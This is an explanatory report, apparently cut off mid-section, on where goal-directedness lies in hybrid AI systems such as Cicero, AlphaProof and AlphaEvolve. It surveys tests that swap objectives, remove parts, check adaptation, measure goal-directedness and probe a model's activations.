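# Hybrid AI systems that join language models to search or reinforcement learning: where the goal-directedness lies

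## What are these hybrid systems, and what is goal-directedness?

This report uses "hybrid AI system" narrowly, to mean a language model joined to a separate search or reinforcement-learning procedure, where the two together determine the output. The language model generates suggestions, such as a chat message, a step in a proof, or a change to a computer program. The search or reinforcement-learning procedure rates them against a fixed objective and selects which to keep. Four well-documented systems fit this description. Meta built Cicero to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Google DeepMind built AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof to prove theorems, and AlphaEvolve to find better algorithms by rewriting code.

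Search programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, pursue one fixed target within a narrow set of legal moves. Language models learn to handle nearly any topic people write about by imitating text. A hybrid system has features of both, and an observer who only watches it win a game or finish a proof cannot tell which part is responsible for pursuing that outcome.

### The building blocks

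A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After "The capital of France is", a trained model gives "Paris" a high probability and "cheese" a tiny one. To write a passage, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The text need not be English. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh, Wu and colleagues trained a language model on geometry proofs written as strings of symbols. Training a model to predict the next token tends to make its output resemble the training data. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the 2022 paper on Cicero, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues point out that ordinary language modelling would have taught their model only to imitate human players' messages.

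A policy assigns probabilities to actions, as a language model does to words. For the opening move in chess, a policy might give 0.5 to moving the king's pawn forward two squares, 0.3 to doing the same with the queen's pawn, and divide the remaining 0.2 among the other 18 legal moves. A value function predicts how well things will go from a given situation. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a position from which a player wins 70 games in 100, draws 20 and loses 10 has a value of 0.6.

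Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions leading to high reward become more frequent. Designers choose the reward, and small choices affect what the system learns. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) gave AlphaProof a reward of −1 for every proof step. A five-step proof earns −5 and an eight-step proof −8, so training pushes the system towards short proofs.

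Tree search looks ahead by examining the possible moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, so that the possibilities branch like a tree. Chess allows 400 sequences after one move by each side, and the number grows too fast for any program to examine every sequence many moves ahead. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many lines of play and steers them towards moves that have a high probability under the policy, have scored well so far, or have seldom been tried. Beam search is a cruder method that keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step and drops the rest.

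Evolutionary search maintains a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the better ones, scores the copies and repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the system AlphaEvolve as this kind of search, in which a language model "mutates" programs and an evaluator serves as the fitness function. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of finding the largest possible graph (a set of points with links between them) that has a certain property. The evaluator runs each candidate program, checks that the graph it builds has the property, and returns the graph's size as the score.

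The last piece is the formal proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic. AlphaProof uses one called Lean. A user states a theorem, for instance that if P and Q both hold then Q and P both hold, and proves it with tactics, which are short commands that transform what remains to be shown. Hubert and colleagues prove this theorem with two commands. Lean's kernel, the small core of trusted code, then verifies the proof. A checker is useful for judging text from a language model because its result does not depend on how persuasive the argument sounds. However, it does not choose the theorem or the tactics.

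### The two parents

Each kind of system that a hybrid combines is one of its parents. AlphaZero is the standard example of the search parent. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it a single network with two outputs, (**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*). For a board position *s*, the network with weights θ returns a policy **p** over moves and a value *v*, its estimate of the final result. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore, and returns a refined policy **π** based on how often it visited each move. The program plays both sides of a game with **π** until the game ends, and the rules supply the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

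*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's policy towards the policy the search found, and the third keeps the weights small.

The objective enters the system only through the number *z*. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes it as surprising that one architecture can play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, using the same algorithm with different rules. Even a slight change in what counts as success alters play. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor that played only Go, maximised the probability of winning; AlphaZero maximises the expected result, because chess and shogi have draws. Given a choice between a certain draw and a gamble with a 45% chance of winning and a 55% chance of losing,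 a program that maximises the probability of winning takes the gamble (0.45 against 0), while one that maximises the expected result takes the draw (0 against −0.10).

The language model, the other component of these hybrids, has no equivalent of *z* while it runs, but it can still act as an agent. A surrounding program gives it a task in words, carries out whatever action the model writes down (such as a web search or a computer command), adds the outcome to the text and calls the model again. The goal is then a sentence in the prompt, and the basic arrangement has no separate component that scores the results. However, developers now often follow imitation with reinforcement learning; Hubert and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. Treating the language model as a pure imitator is therefore an idealisation that is reasonable for Cicero's dialogue model but inaccurate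 for many current models.

### One structure in four systems

The four hybrids share three roles. A proposer generates candidates. A scorer rates them against the objective, which is the quantity or condition set by the designers or the user. A search loop calls the other two repeatedly and selects what to keep, expand or output. The table follows Bakhtin and colleagues for Cicero, Trinh and colleagues for AlphaGeometry, Hubert and colleagues for AlphaProof, and Novikov and colleagues for AlphaEvolve. The limits on an AlphaEvolve run come from Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the manual for the commercial version.

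| | Cicero | AlphaGeometry | AlphaProof | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What proposes | A dialogue model writes messages; a model of human play suggests likely moves | A language model suggests extra points to add to the diagram | A 3-billion-parameter network suggests Lean tactics | A set of Gemini models suggests edits to a program |
| What scores | A value function rates moves; filters reject poor messages | A symbolic engine deduces what follows and detects the theorem; the model's own score ranks the options | The same network estimates the steps remaining; Lean verifies the proof | The user's evaluation function |
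| What searches | piKL, a planning algorithm that refines predictions of every player's moves | Beam search | Tree search on AlphaZero's pattern | An evolutionary loop with a database of programs |
| Who fixed the objective | The rules of Diplomacy, and designers who added a penalty for straying from human play | Whoever states the theorem | Whoever states the theorem; the designers set the cost per step | The user |
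| What ends the run | One player controls most of the supply centres, the remaining players agree to a draw, or the turn limit arrives | The engine reaches the theorem, or the loop hits its maximum number of rounds | Lean verifies a complete proof, or the computing budget runs out | The run reaches its set number of programs or its time limit |

In the game Diplomacy, seven players compete for supply centres on a map. They negotiate in private before each turn and then move simultaneously, and they don't have to keep their promises.

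The systems are less alike than the rows make them look. In AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, the language model makes a suggestion and something else evaluates it. Cicero plans before it writes its messages. According to Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the system predicts what every player will do, refines the prediction by planning, chooses intended moves for itself and its partner, and only then generates candidate messages and filters them. If Cicero is playing France and the plan has England supporting a French move into Burgundy, the dialogue model writes a polite request to England for that support.

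The language models in these systems differ greatly. AlphaGeometry's has 151 million parameters and learned only from synthetic proofs. Cicero's has 2.7 billion parameters and learned from internet text, then from human Diplomacy games. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as coupling a pre-trained language model with the AlphaZero algorithm, but reinforcement learning has since trained that model further, and the same weights produce both the tactics and the value estimates. AlphaEvolve uses general-purpose Gemini models, which the user can replace with others.

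### Goal-directedness and agency

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its bringing about an outcome, and would change if the outcome required something else. A navigation program and a printed sheet of directions can both get a traveller to the railway station. If a street on the route is closed, the program finds another route, while the sheet still lists the closed street. The program is more goal-directed because its output depends on what reaching the station requires now, rather than what it required when someone wrote the directions. This is a matter of degree, since a program may cope with closed streets but fail when a ferry is cancelled. The definition leaves open whether the system has desires or experience.

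Agency includes goal-directedness, but also autonomy, planning, and the range of actions open to the system. Each is a matter of degree, and a system can easily have much of one and little of another. AlphaZero plans deeply towards a fixed result, but it can only make legal moves on a board. A language model with access to a computer can act in thousands of ways and may still drift from its task. The word "agent" in research papers reveals little about which of these properties a system has, since researchers apply it to Cicero, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve alike, and in reinforcement learning it means whatever selects the actions.

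### The two questions

The goal-directedness of a hybrid system might lie in the scorer, the search loop, the proposer, or some combination that no single part could replace. In the table, the objective appears as a number or a verdict in the scorer, but the proposers receive it too, so the goal may not sit in the scorer alone. AlphaGeometry's model reads the theorem's conclusion along with its premises, and AlphaProof's network reads the goals that are still open. For AlphaEvolve, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) lists a plain-language problem statement among the things a user supplies, and explains that it goes into the prompt to help the model understand what the user intends. An AlphaEvolve run therefore has its goal written in both code and English. Finding out which version guides the run takes experiments that remove or swap a part and record what changes.

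The other question is whether a hybrid is as strong an agent as its stronger component. It could be stronger, because a language model can add actions that a search program alone lacks, such as negotiating with people. But a search loop can only select from the candidates it is given, so a weak proposer limits the whole system. Cicero's designers also deliberately restrained its planner by penalising moves that human players would be unlikely to make. Agency has several dimensions, so a hybrid may match its stronger component on one and fall short on another.

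A developer or inspector who knows where the goal lies knows which part of the system to examine, and which part to change in order to change what the system pursues. Google Cloud says AlphaEvolve "strictly maximizes all numerical metrics", so a user who wants a program to respond faster must submit the response time with a minus sign in front. If the user leaves out the minus sign, the slowest programs rank highest, even if the problem statement asks for speed. Adding that one character to the evaluation code fixes the ranking, whereas a better language model would not change it. Google replaced the default model on June 30 and again on September 29, 2026, and has scheduled another change for October 26. A user who keeps the same evaluation function through these changes keeps the same scored objective, even though a different model proposes the programs.

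Responsibility is split along the same line. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* says that Google provides the language models, the program database and the component that writes the prompts, while the customer must design the evaluator. If the goal is in the evaluator, an inspector who wants to know the goal of a run should start with the customer's code. If much of the goal-directedness is in the language model's weights, that code could look harmless while the system pursued a different goal, and the developer would have to retrain or replace the model to fix the problem.

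## How can one tell which part carries the goal?

A hybrid's code shows where its objective is written, but the part that contains the objective may contribute little to achieving it. Researchers can use four further tests. They can replace the objective and observe what the system then pursues, or remove a component and measure how much worse the system performs. They can also ask whether a component would act differently if its actions had different effects, and whether assuming it has a goal predicts its behaviour better than a mechanical description does. These tests measure different things and can give conflicting results for the same component. The reason is easier to see in an imaginary machine with only two parts.

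### A generator and a checker

Suppose a lock opens with a single three-digit combination. A generator prints random numbers from 000 to 999 and has no information about the lock. A checker tries each number and keeps the first one that opens the lock. If every number fails, the machine outputs the last one it tried.

Each draw opens the lock with probability *p* = 0.001. All *n* draws fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of success is

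1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance of success is 63% for 1,000 draws and 99.3% for 5,000. A thousand draws do not guarantee success because the generator repeats some numbers and misses others. If the lock needs four digits, *p* is 0 and the machine fails however long it runs.

The machine works toward opening the lock only because a loop connects the generator to the checker. The generator prints the same kind of numbers whether or not there is a lock, and the checker cannot produce a number at all. An observer who saw only the output might mistakenly conclude that some part of the machine was working to open the lock.

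There is a limit to what the checker can add. If the generator produces some outcome with probability *p* per draw, selection from *n* draws can raise that probability to at most *np*, whatever the checker prefers. A thousand draws turn a one-in-a-trillion outcome into a one-in-a-billion outcome at best. A related bound covers the whole distribution of outputs. The usual measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over outputs of the new distribution, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Keeping the best of *n* draws moves the distribution by at most

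log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats

Selection makes a candidate that scores better than a fraction *F* of everything the generator produces *nF*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times as likely to be the output. The expression above is the average logarithm of that factor. For 1,000 draws the bound is 5.9 nats, but ties make the shift smaller. The lock machine's failed numbers all tie with each other, so its shift is only 3.7 nats.

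The logarithm grows slowly, so doubling the number of draws adds only about 0.7 nats, and a shift of 20 nats takes more than a billion draws. Improving the generator is usually more efficient. At *p* = 0.001 the machine needs 2,302 draws for a 90% chance of success; at *p* = 0.1 it needs 22. A designer can therefore get the same result with more search or a better generator, and one cannot tell which the designer chose from the success rate alone.

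### Replacing the objective

If the checker is connected to a different lock, the machine opens that lock instead. Replacing the generator with another source of random digits does not change which lock the machine opens. The checker's connection to the lock therefore determines the machine's goal. Changing the sign of a metric in an AlphaEvolve evaluator is like connecting the checker to a different lock.

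Swaps are harder to interpret when the objective appears in two places, as it does in AlphaEvolve's prompt and evaluator. The two versions normally agree, so to separate their effects an experimenter would have to make them conflict, for example by prompting for fast programs while the evaluator rewards short ones. A second run with the two criteria exchanged would guard against one of them simply being easier to satisfy. If both runs produce the kind of program the evaluator rewards, the evaluator decides the outcome.

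A failed swap is ambiguous. The machine will fail to open a four-digit lock because its generator can't produce the right number, so the failure is no evidence that it is still pursuing the old lock. To show that a proposer holds on to an earlier goal, an experimenter needs to see it continue to reach the earlier target and needs separate evidence that it could have reached the new one.

Even a clear result shows only which part sets the target. A different part may work out how to reach it, as a navigation program finds the route to whatever address the driver enters.

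### Removing a part

The complete lock machine, with 1,000 draws, opens the lock 63% of the time. Without its checker, it outputs a random number and opens the lock 0.1% of the time. Without its generator, it outputs nothing and never opens the lock. This ablation shows that both parts are necessary, but removing the generator causes a slightly larger drop, even though the generator has no information about the goal. A drop in performance measures how much a part contributes to success, and a part can contribute a great deal without being directed at anything.

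The credit also can't be divided between the parts. The generator scores 0.1% alone, the checker 0%, and the two together 63%, so nearly all the success comes from the combination. The opposite problem arises when parts duplicate each other. If a system has two identical checkers, removing either one changes nothing, and a careless experimenter could conclude that checking is unimportant.

Replacing a part with a weaker version is often more informative than removing it to see whether the system breaks. If a random proposer does almost as well as a trained one, most of the goal-directedness lies in the search. If the trained proposer does nearly as well with the search switched off, much of the goal-directedness has moved into the proposer's weights. The published ablations of AlphaGeometry and AlphaEvolve include comparisons of this kind.

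### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit, which would choose another price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to cost, with a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly and block it, which would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

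They turn the definition into a procedure, using the example of a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. If the probability that the cheese is on the right is changed to 0.1, the mouse's chances of getting it by going right or left are swapped, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn about the change goes left.

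Kenton and colleagues draw the situation as a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. They add a second layer of variables, called mechanisms, for the rules behind the first: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese. To find the arrows, an experimenter changes one variable, holds all but one of the others fixed, and records whether that one responds. If the mouse's decision rule responds to the slipperiness of the ice or the location of the cheese, it gets an arrow from whichever variable it responds to.

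One more step separates what the mouse wants from what is only useful to it. The experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese, so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats. A cheese-seeking mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. The mouse still responds to the cheese's own mechanism under the equivalent check, so the procedure labels the cheese as the mouse's objective and the choice of direction as its decision.

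The test clearly shows that the lock machine adapts as a whole, but neither of its parts does. If the final number is treated as the machine's decision, changing the combination changes the distribution of final numbers. The generator's distribution and the checker's rule stay the same. Even if someone rewired the machine to output the rejected numbers, the checker would still approve the number that opens the lock.

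#### An actor and a critic

Reinforcement-learning systems often have two adapting parts, which can have different objectives. In the one-step version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, a critic estimates the reward for each possible action, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the actual reward *R*. The actor's objective is *Y*, the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's objective is to be accurate, which they write as −(*R* − *Y*)².

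Suppose the critic's estimate is 2 for going left and 5 for going right, so the actor goes right. If the true reward for going right falls to 1, the actor continues to go right until the critic revises its estimate, because the actor responds to changes in the world only through the critic. The critic's objective is to make accurate estimates, not to get a high reward. The pair therefore reliably seeks high reward even though neither part has it as its own objective.

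Someone who draws the wrong diagram can miss this. If the diagram treats the actor as a passive channel and the critic as the only agent, the analysis finds no incentive to influence the state or the reward, because influencing them doesn't serve the critic's only objective, which is accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect, since the system as a whole is trying to influence both. A coarser diagram with one agent, one action and one reward gives the right answer. In a hybrid, a proposer that follows a scorer's ratings is in much the same position as the actor, so someone who inspects the parts separately could find no problem with any of them and still miss the system's goal.

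A scorer can also influence the objective more than its designers intended. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make content-recommendation systems safer by rewarding them for the clicks a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks, which is meant to remove the incentive to change people's opinions. But if engineers built the model from past user data, a change in how people react to recommended content changes the predicted clicks and therefore the recommendations, so the system still adapts to its effect on people through its scorer.

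#### Where the test can fail

The answer depends on how much of a system's history one counts as part of the system. A thermostat will not adapt if someone alters the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, whose weights are frozen.

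The procedure also depends on which variables the investigator puts in the graph. If the true objective is missing, the procedure labels whatever variables lead directly to it as the objective. If two agents share one objective, as a person and a robot assistant might, the procedure merges them into a single agent. In hybrids, the proposer and the search loop often work towards the same theorem or score, so the procedure would not separate them.

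MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that an investigator can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. They also object that the procedure gives a yes-or-no answer where a matter of degree would be more appropriate. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build a graded notion of agency on the same adaptation test, and argue that a system can have more agency than any of its parts because of how the parts interact. Theirs is a position paper, so it offers possible mechanisms rather than measurements. The lock machine and the actor-critic pair show that such a system is at least possible.

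### Does assuming a goal improve prediction?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates this idea with cases such as a falling stone. Newton's laws explain why the stone's path is curved, while saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

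Their method compares two families of explanation. A device is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent is something that acts, perhaps imperfectly, to achieve a goal. The method starts from even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>)

Each *M* is the probability of the observed behaviour under a family of explanations, averaged over the family's members. If a path through a maze has a probability of 0.02 under the agent family and 0.005 under the device family, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.8.

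Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. Each agent explanation treated one of the balloons as the triangle's destination. The device explanations were tables that gave the triangle's next move based on its last move and the square in front of it, such as a rule to turn at every wall. Some paths looked more like an agent's and others more like a device's. A path that switched between balloons could still count as an agent's if it switched rarely.

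MacDermott and colleagues replace this choice between two families with a quantity, maximum entropy goal-directedness. For an objective *U* and a system that behaves according to the policy π, they define it as

MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log π′(*D* | Pa<sub>*D*</sub>) − log 1/|dom(*D*)| ) ]

Here *D* is a decision, Pa<sub>*D*</sub> is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. Each hypothesis π′ is the most random policy that would achieve a given level of success at *U*, with one hypothesis for every level. The formula takes the accuracy of the hypothesis that best predicts the actual behaviour and subtracts the accuracy of a blind guess.

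In their example a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best hypothesis also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the average log-probability of its predictions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most that one choice between two options allows, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. (One that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.)

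With 1,000 draws, the lock machine as a whole has a goal-directedness of 3.7 nats out of a possible 6.9, while the generator alone has zero. The machine's figure equals the earlier figure for the distance that selection moves the output, because the generator's distribution is itself a blind guess.

Success at an easy goal is weak evidence that a system was aiming for it, because many kinds of behaviour would succeed. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best route across a small grid with a cliff along one edge, then enlarged the goal area from one square to three. Goal-directedness, measured against the stated reward, fell from 37.8 to 16.8, although the route was optimal both times. Similarly, when a hybrid proves an easy theorem, its success gives little reason to believe that it was aiming for a proof.

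The choice of target matters even more. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very informative. If a system takes instructions, the target has to include them, or a system that faithfully does whatever its user asks will look aimless. The measure also covers only the situations in which someone observed the system, and the investigator must be able to run other policies in the same environment. The computation may be infeasible for the large systems in the earlier table.

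### Two tests, two answers

The last two tests give different results for policy networks, a component that matters for hybrids. AlphaGo, a Go program that preceded AlphaZero, included a policy network that plays at a high level without any search. Orseau and colleagues give it as an example of a purely reactive system that is still naturally described in terms of goals, because a mechanical account would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. The same network with frozen weights is generally not an agent by the standard of Kenton and colleagues, because it would play the same moves if the rules changed to reward losing.

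This report's definition of goal-directedness has two halves, and each test measures one. The prediction test shows that the network has the first half, because its behaviour is explained by its bringing about wins. The adaptation test shows that it largely lacks the second, because its behaviour would not change if winning required something else.

The halves differ in when the optimisation happens. Direct optimisation searches afresh on each problem, while amortised optimisation happens in training, which stores the results in a network's weights. Suppose the lock's manufacturer derives each combination from the serial number. The generator and checker try numbers until one works, without using the serial number. A network trained on thousands of serial numbers and their combinations gets the answer in one guess. If the manufacturer then changes the formula, the generator and checker open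 the new locks as often as the old ones, but the network still produces combinations based on the old formula.

A test that swaps the objective therefore has to specify when the swap happens. Changing the objective before training will redirect both the part that searches and the part that is trained, while changing it in a running system will redirect the search but may leave the trained part aimed at the old target. AlphaZero mixes the two kinds of part, because its network learns to imitate the moves that its search produces. If someone reversed the winning condition of a finished AlphaZero, the new rule would affect the search only in lines of play that reached the end of the game. In all other lines, the search would rely on value estimates from a network trained under the old rule.

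How much a checker can do also depends on a distinction that Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, calls selection versus control. In selection, a system can easily generate many candidates, test each one and discard the failures. In control, it has a single course of action and can't undo the consequences, like a driver on an icy road. If the lock jams permanently after one wrong number, the generator and checker again have only a 0.1% chance of opening it, although neither part has changed.

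AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve mostly do selection. A failed proof step or a slow program only wastes some computing time, and the scorer tests the actual step or program. Cicero also has to deal with control. It can compare many possible moves in its planner, but it can't take back a message or an order once it has sent it. The planner therefore has to rate moves by predicting what the other players will do, and a wrong prediction can send Cicero in a direction that nobody chose. Selection also leaves a record that investigators can use. The rejected candidates show what the proposer would have done alone, and comparing them with the final output shows how much the scorer changed.

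### Is the goal only in the eye of the beholder?

Every test so far required an investigator to name a possible goal and choose variables. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system, and a different model would give a different score.

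Their most persuasive argument is about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now rather than later. Watching it run doesn't show which goal it has, and each possible goal predicts different behavior in the next maze. They add that when two mice compete, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Diplomacy, with seven players, is a much larger case of the same problem.

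Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples are weaker. For example, they object that in a maze without cheese, random wandering is indistinguishable from the pursuit of cheese. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every behaviour in that maze a score of zero. That seems right, since nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese.

They are equally sceptical about looking for goals inside a network. Two systems could pursue the same goal with completely different internal workings, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could be looking for cheese while registering only that it wants something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and found that another network could not tell from the weights which task each had learned. This experiment supports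 a narrower conclusion than theirs, because it examined only weights, which stay fixed while a network runs. Most researchers who look for goals instead examine activations, the values a network computes as it processes a particular input.

The objection is weaker when comparing parts than when judging a whole system. Deciding whether the lock machine "really" wants to open locks, or only to output the number 417, requires choosing a description. But an investigator can find out which part to change so that the machine opens a different lock by trying both. The investigator still decides where one part ends and the next begins, so the answer still depends partly on the observer. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and describe a choice of variables as a frame.

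### Adding evidence from inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) respond to such doubts in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by combining tests of behaviour with probes, small networks that learn to read information from a larger model's activations. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B fully visible mazes drawn in text and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floor to dense walls.

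The model chose the optimal step less often in larger and denser mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or exchanging the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt did not fully override this association.

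The probes recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's activations. They identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Researchers can use this map to check whether a bad move came from errors in the map itself. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. Behaviour alone could not have distinguished these mistakes from moves that weren't aimed at the goal. The probes also decoded some of the model's plans. After the model had reasoned about the maze, they predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

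Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded one, so the decoded map is an imperfect copy of whatever the model was using. More importantly, a probe shows that information is present, not that the model acts on it. Arghal and colleagues tested this by overwriting activations with those from a maze where the goal was somewhere else. Overwriting a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map did not affect the moves. The moves changed only when every layer was overwritten at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They leave the causal link as an open problem. Their study also still depends on an observer, since the researchers set the goal and decided what to probe for.

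Hybrids are in some ways easier to study than a single language model. Their parts exchange moves, scores or programs that people can read, so an experimenter can often replace the scorer and leave the proposer unchanged without interpreting any activations. The useless key shows why the proposer still needs its own examination, because a language model can bring in habits from training that nobody put in the objective, and a scorer will remove them only if they lower the score. AlphaProof is the difficult case among the four because one network supplies both the tactics and the value estimates. Retraining it to change one would probably change the other, so separating them would require examining the network's internals.

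## Does Cicero's planner or its language model pursue victory?

Cicero's design suggests that its planner pursues victory and its language model puts the plans into words. An investigator can trace each plan from the value estimate that led to its selection to the messages sent to other players. The value function that produces this estimate does not take messages as input, and the dialogue model that writes the messages does not estimate who is winning. But imitation of human players shapes the plans as well as the messages, and Cicero's victories might still depend on its messages.

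### What counts as winning

Diplomacy's map has 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 of them wins outright and takes 100% of the score, but most games end without such a win. In the league that Cicero entered, play stopped after the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was then proportional to the square of their number of centres. Four survivors with 14, 10, 6 and 4 centres would get 56%, 29%, 10% and 5%. The average share among the seven players is always 14.3%.

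Cicero's value function predicts each player's final share of the score from the board and recent orders. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain that all of Cicero's value estimates come from this network, which they trained through reinforcement learning without dialogue. Simulating conversations in every practice game would have taken too much computation. Cicero's objective is therefore a high expected share of the score, and the network that estimates this share does not take dialogue as input.

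### Predicting what everyone will do

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. Cicero has just proposed that they stop, so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. When England replies, Cicero plans again, as it does after every message it sends or receives.

Cicero's planner starts with a human-imitation policy, written τ. This network, trained on human games, takes in the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations, and assigns a probability to each set of orders a player might submit. There are far too many possible sets to examine, so for each player Cicero draws 30 candidates from this network and 30 from a faster one that ignores dialogue, then keeps the 35 most likely under τ.

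A player that only followed the imitation policy, τ, would be easy to fool. In one position that Brown and colleagues describe, τ gave a 94% probability to England sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and τ now gave Belgium 85%. In human games, players usually thank each other for agreements they have really made, so the network had learned that thanks predict a move, but not that the agreement causes it.

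The planning algorithm, piKL, corrects these predictions. It assumes that each player *i* wants a high score but also plays somewhat like a human, and so maximises

*U*<sub>*i*</sub>(π<sub>*i*</sub>, π<sub>−*i*</sub>) = *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(π<sub>*i*</sub>, π<sub>−*i*</sub>) − λ *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ τ<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here π<sub>*i*</sub> is the player's policy, π<sub>−*i*</sub> is everyone else's, and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the player's expected score. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the player's policy and the human-imitation policy, multiplied by λ, which sets the price of departing from human habits. In each round, piKL calculates a new policy in which the probability of an action *a* is

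π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected score of that action against the current predictions for the other players. It averages the new policy with those of earlier rounds, recalculates *Q* and repeats, because each player's best move depends on what the others do.

Suppose Germany has promised to support France. The imitation policy gives a 90% probability to Germany keeping the promise and 10% to an attack, but the attack would raise Germany's expected score from 0.15 to 0.20. piKL raises the probability of an attack to 15% with λ = 0.1 and to 94% with λ = 0.01, because a smaller λ gives less weight to imitating humans relative to expected score.

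Cicero cannot know which kind of player Germany is, so it spreads its prediction over six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3. If the expected scores stayed fixed, this would give a 60% chance of attack. No part of Cicero asks whether Germany is lying. The planner only compares what people usually do after such a promise with what Germany would gain by breaking it. (In practice Cicero also raises λ when a position is volatile, and multiplies it by ten on the first turn, when human openings vary a lot.)

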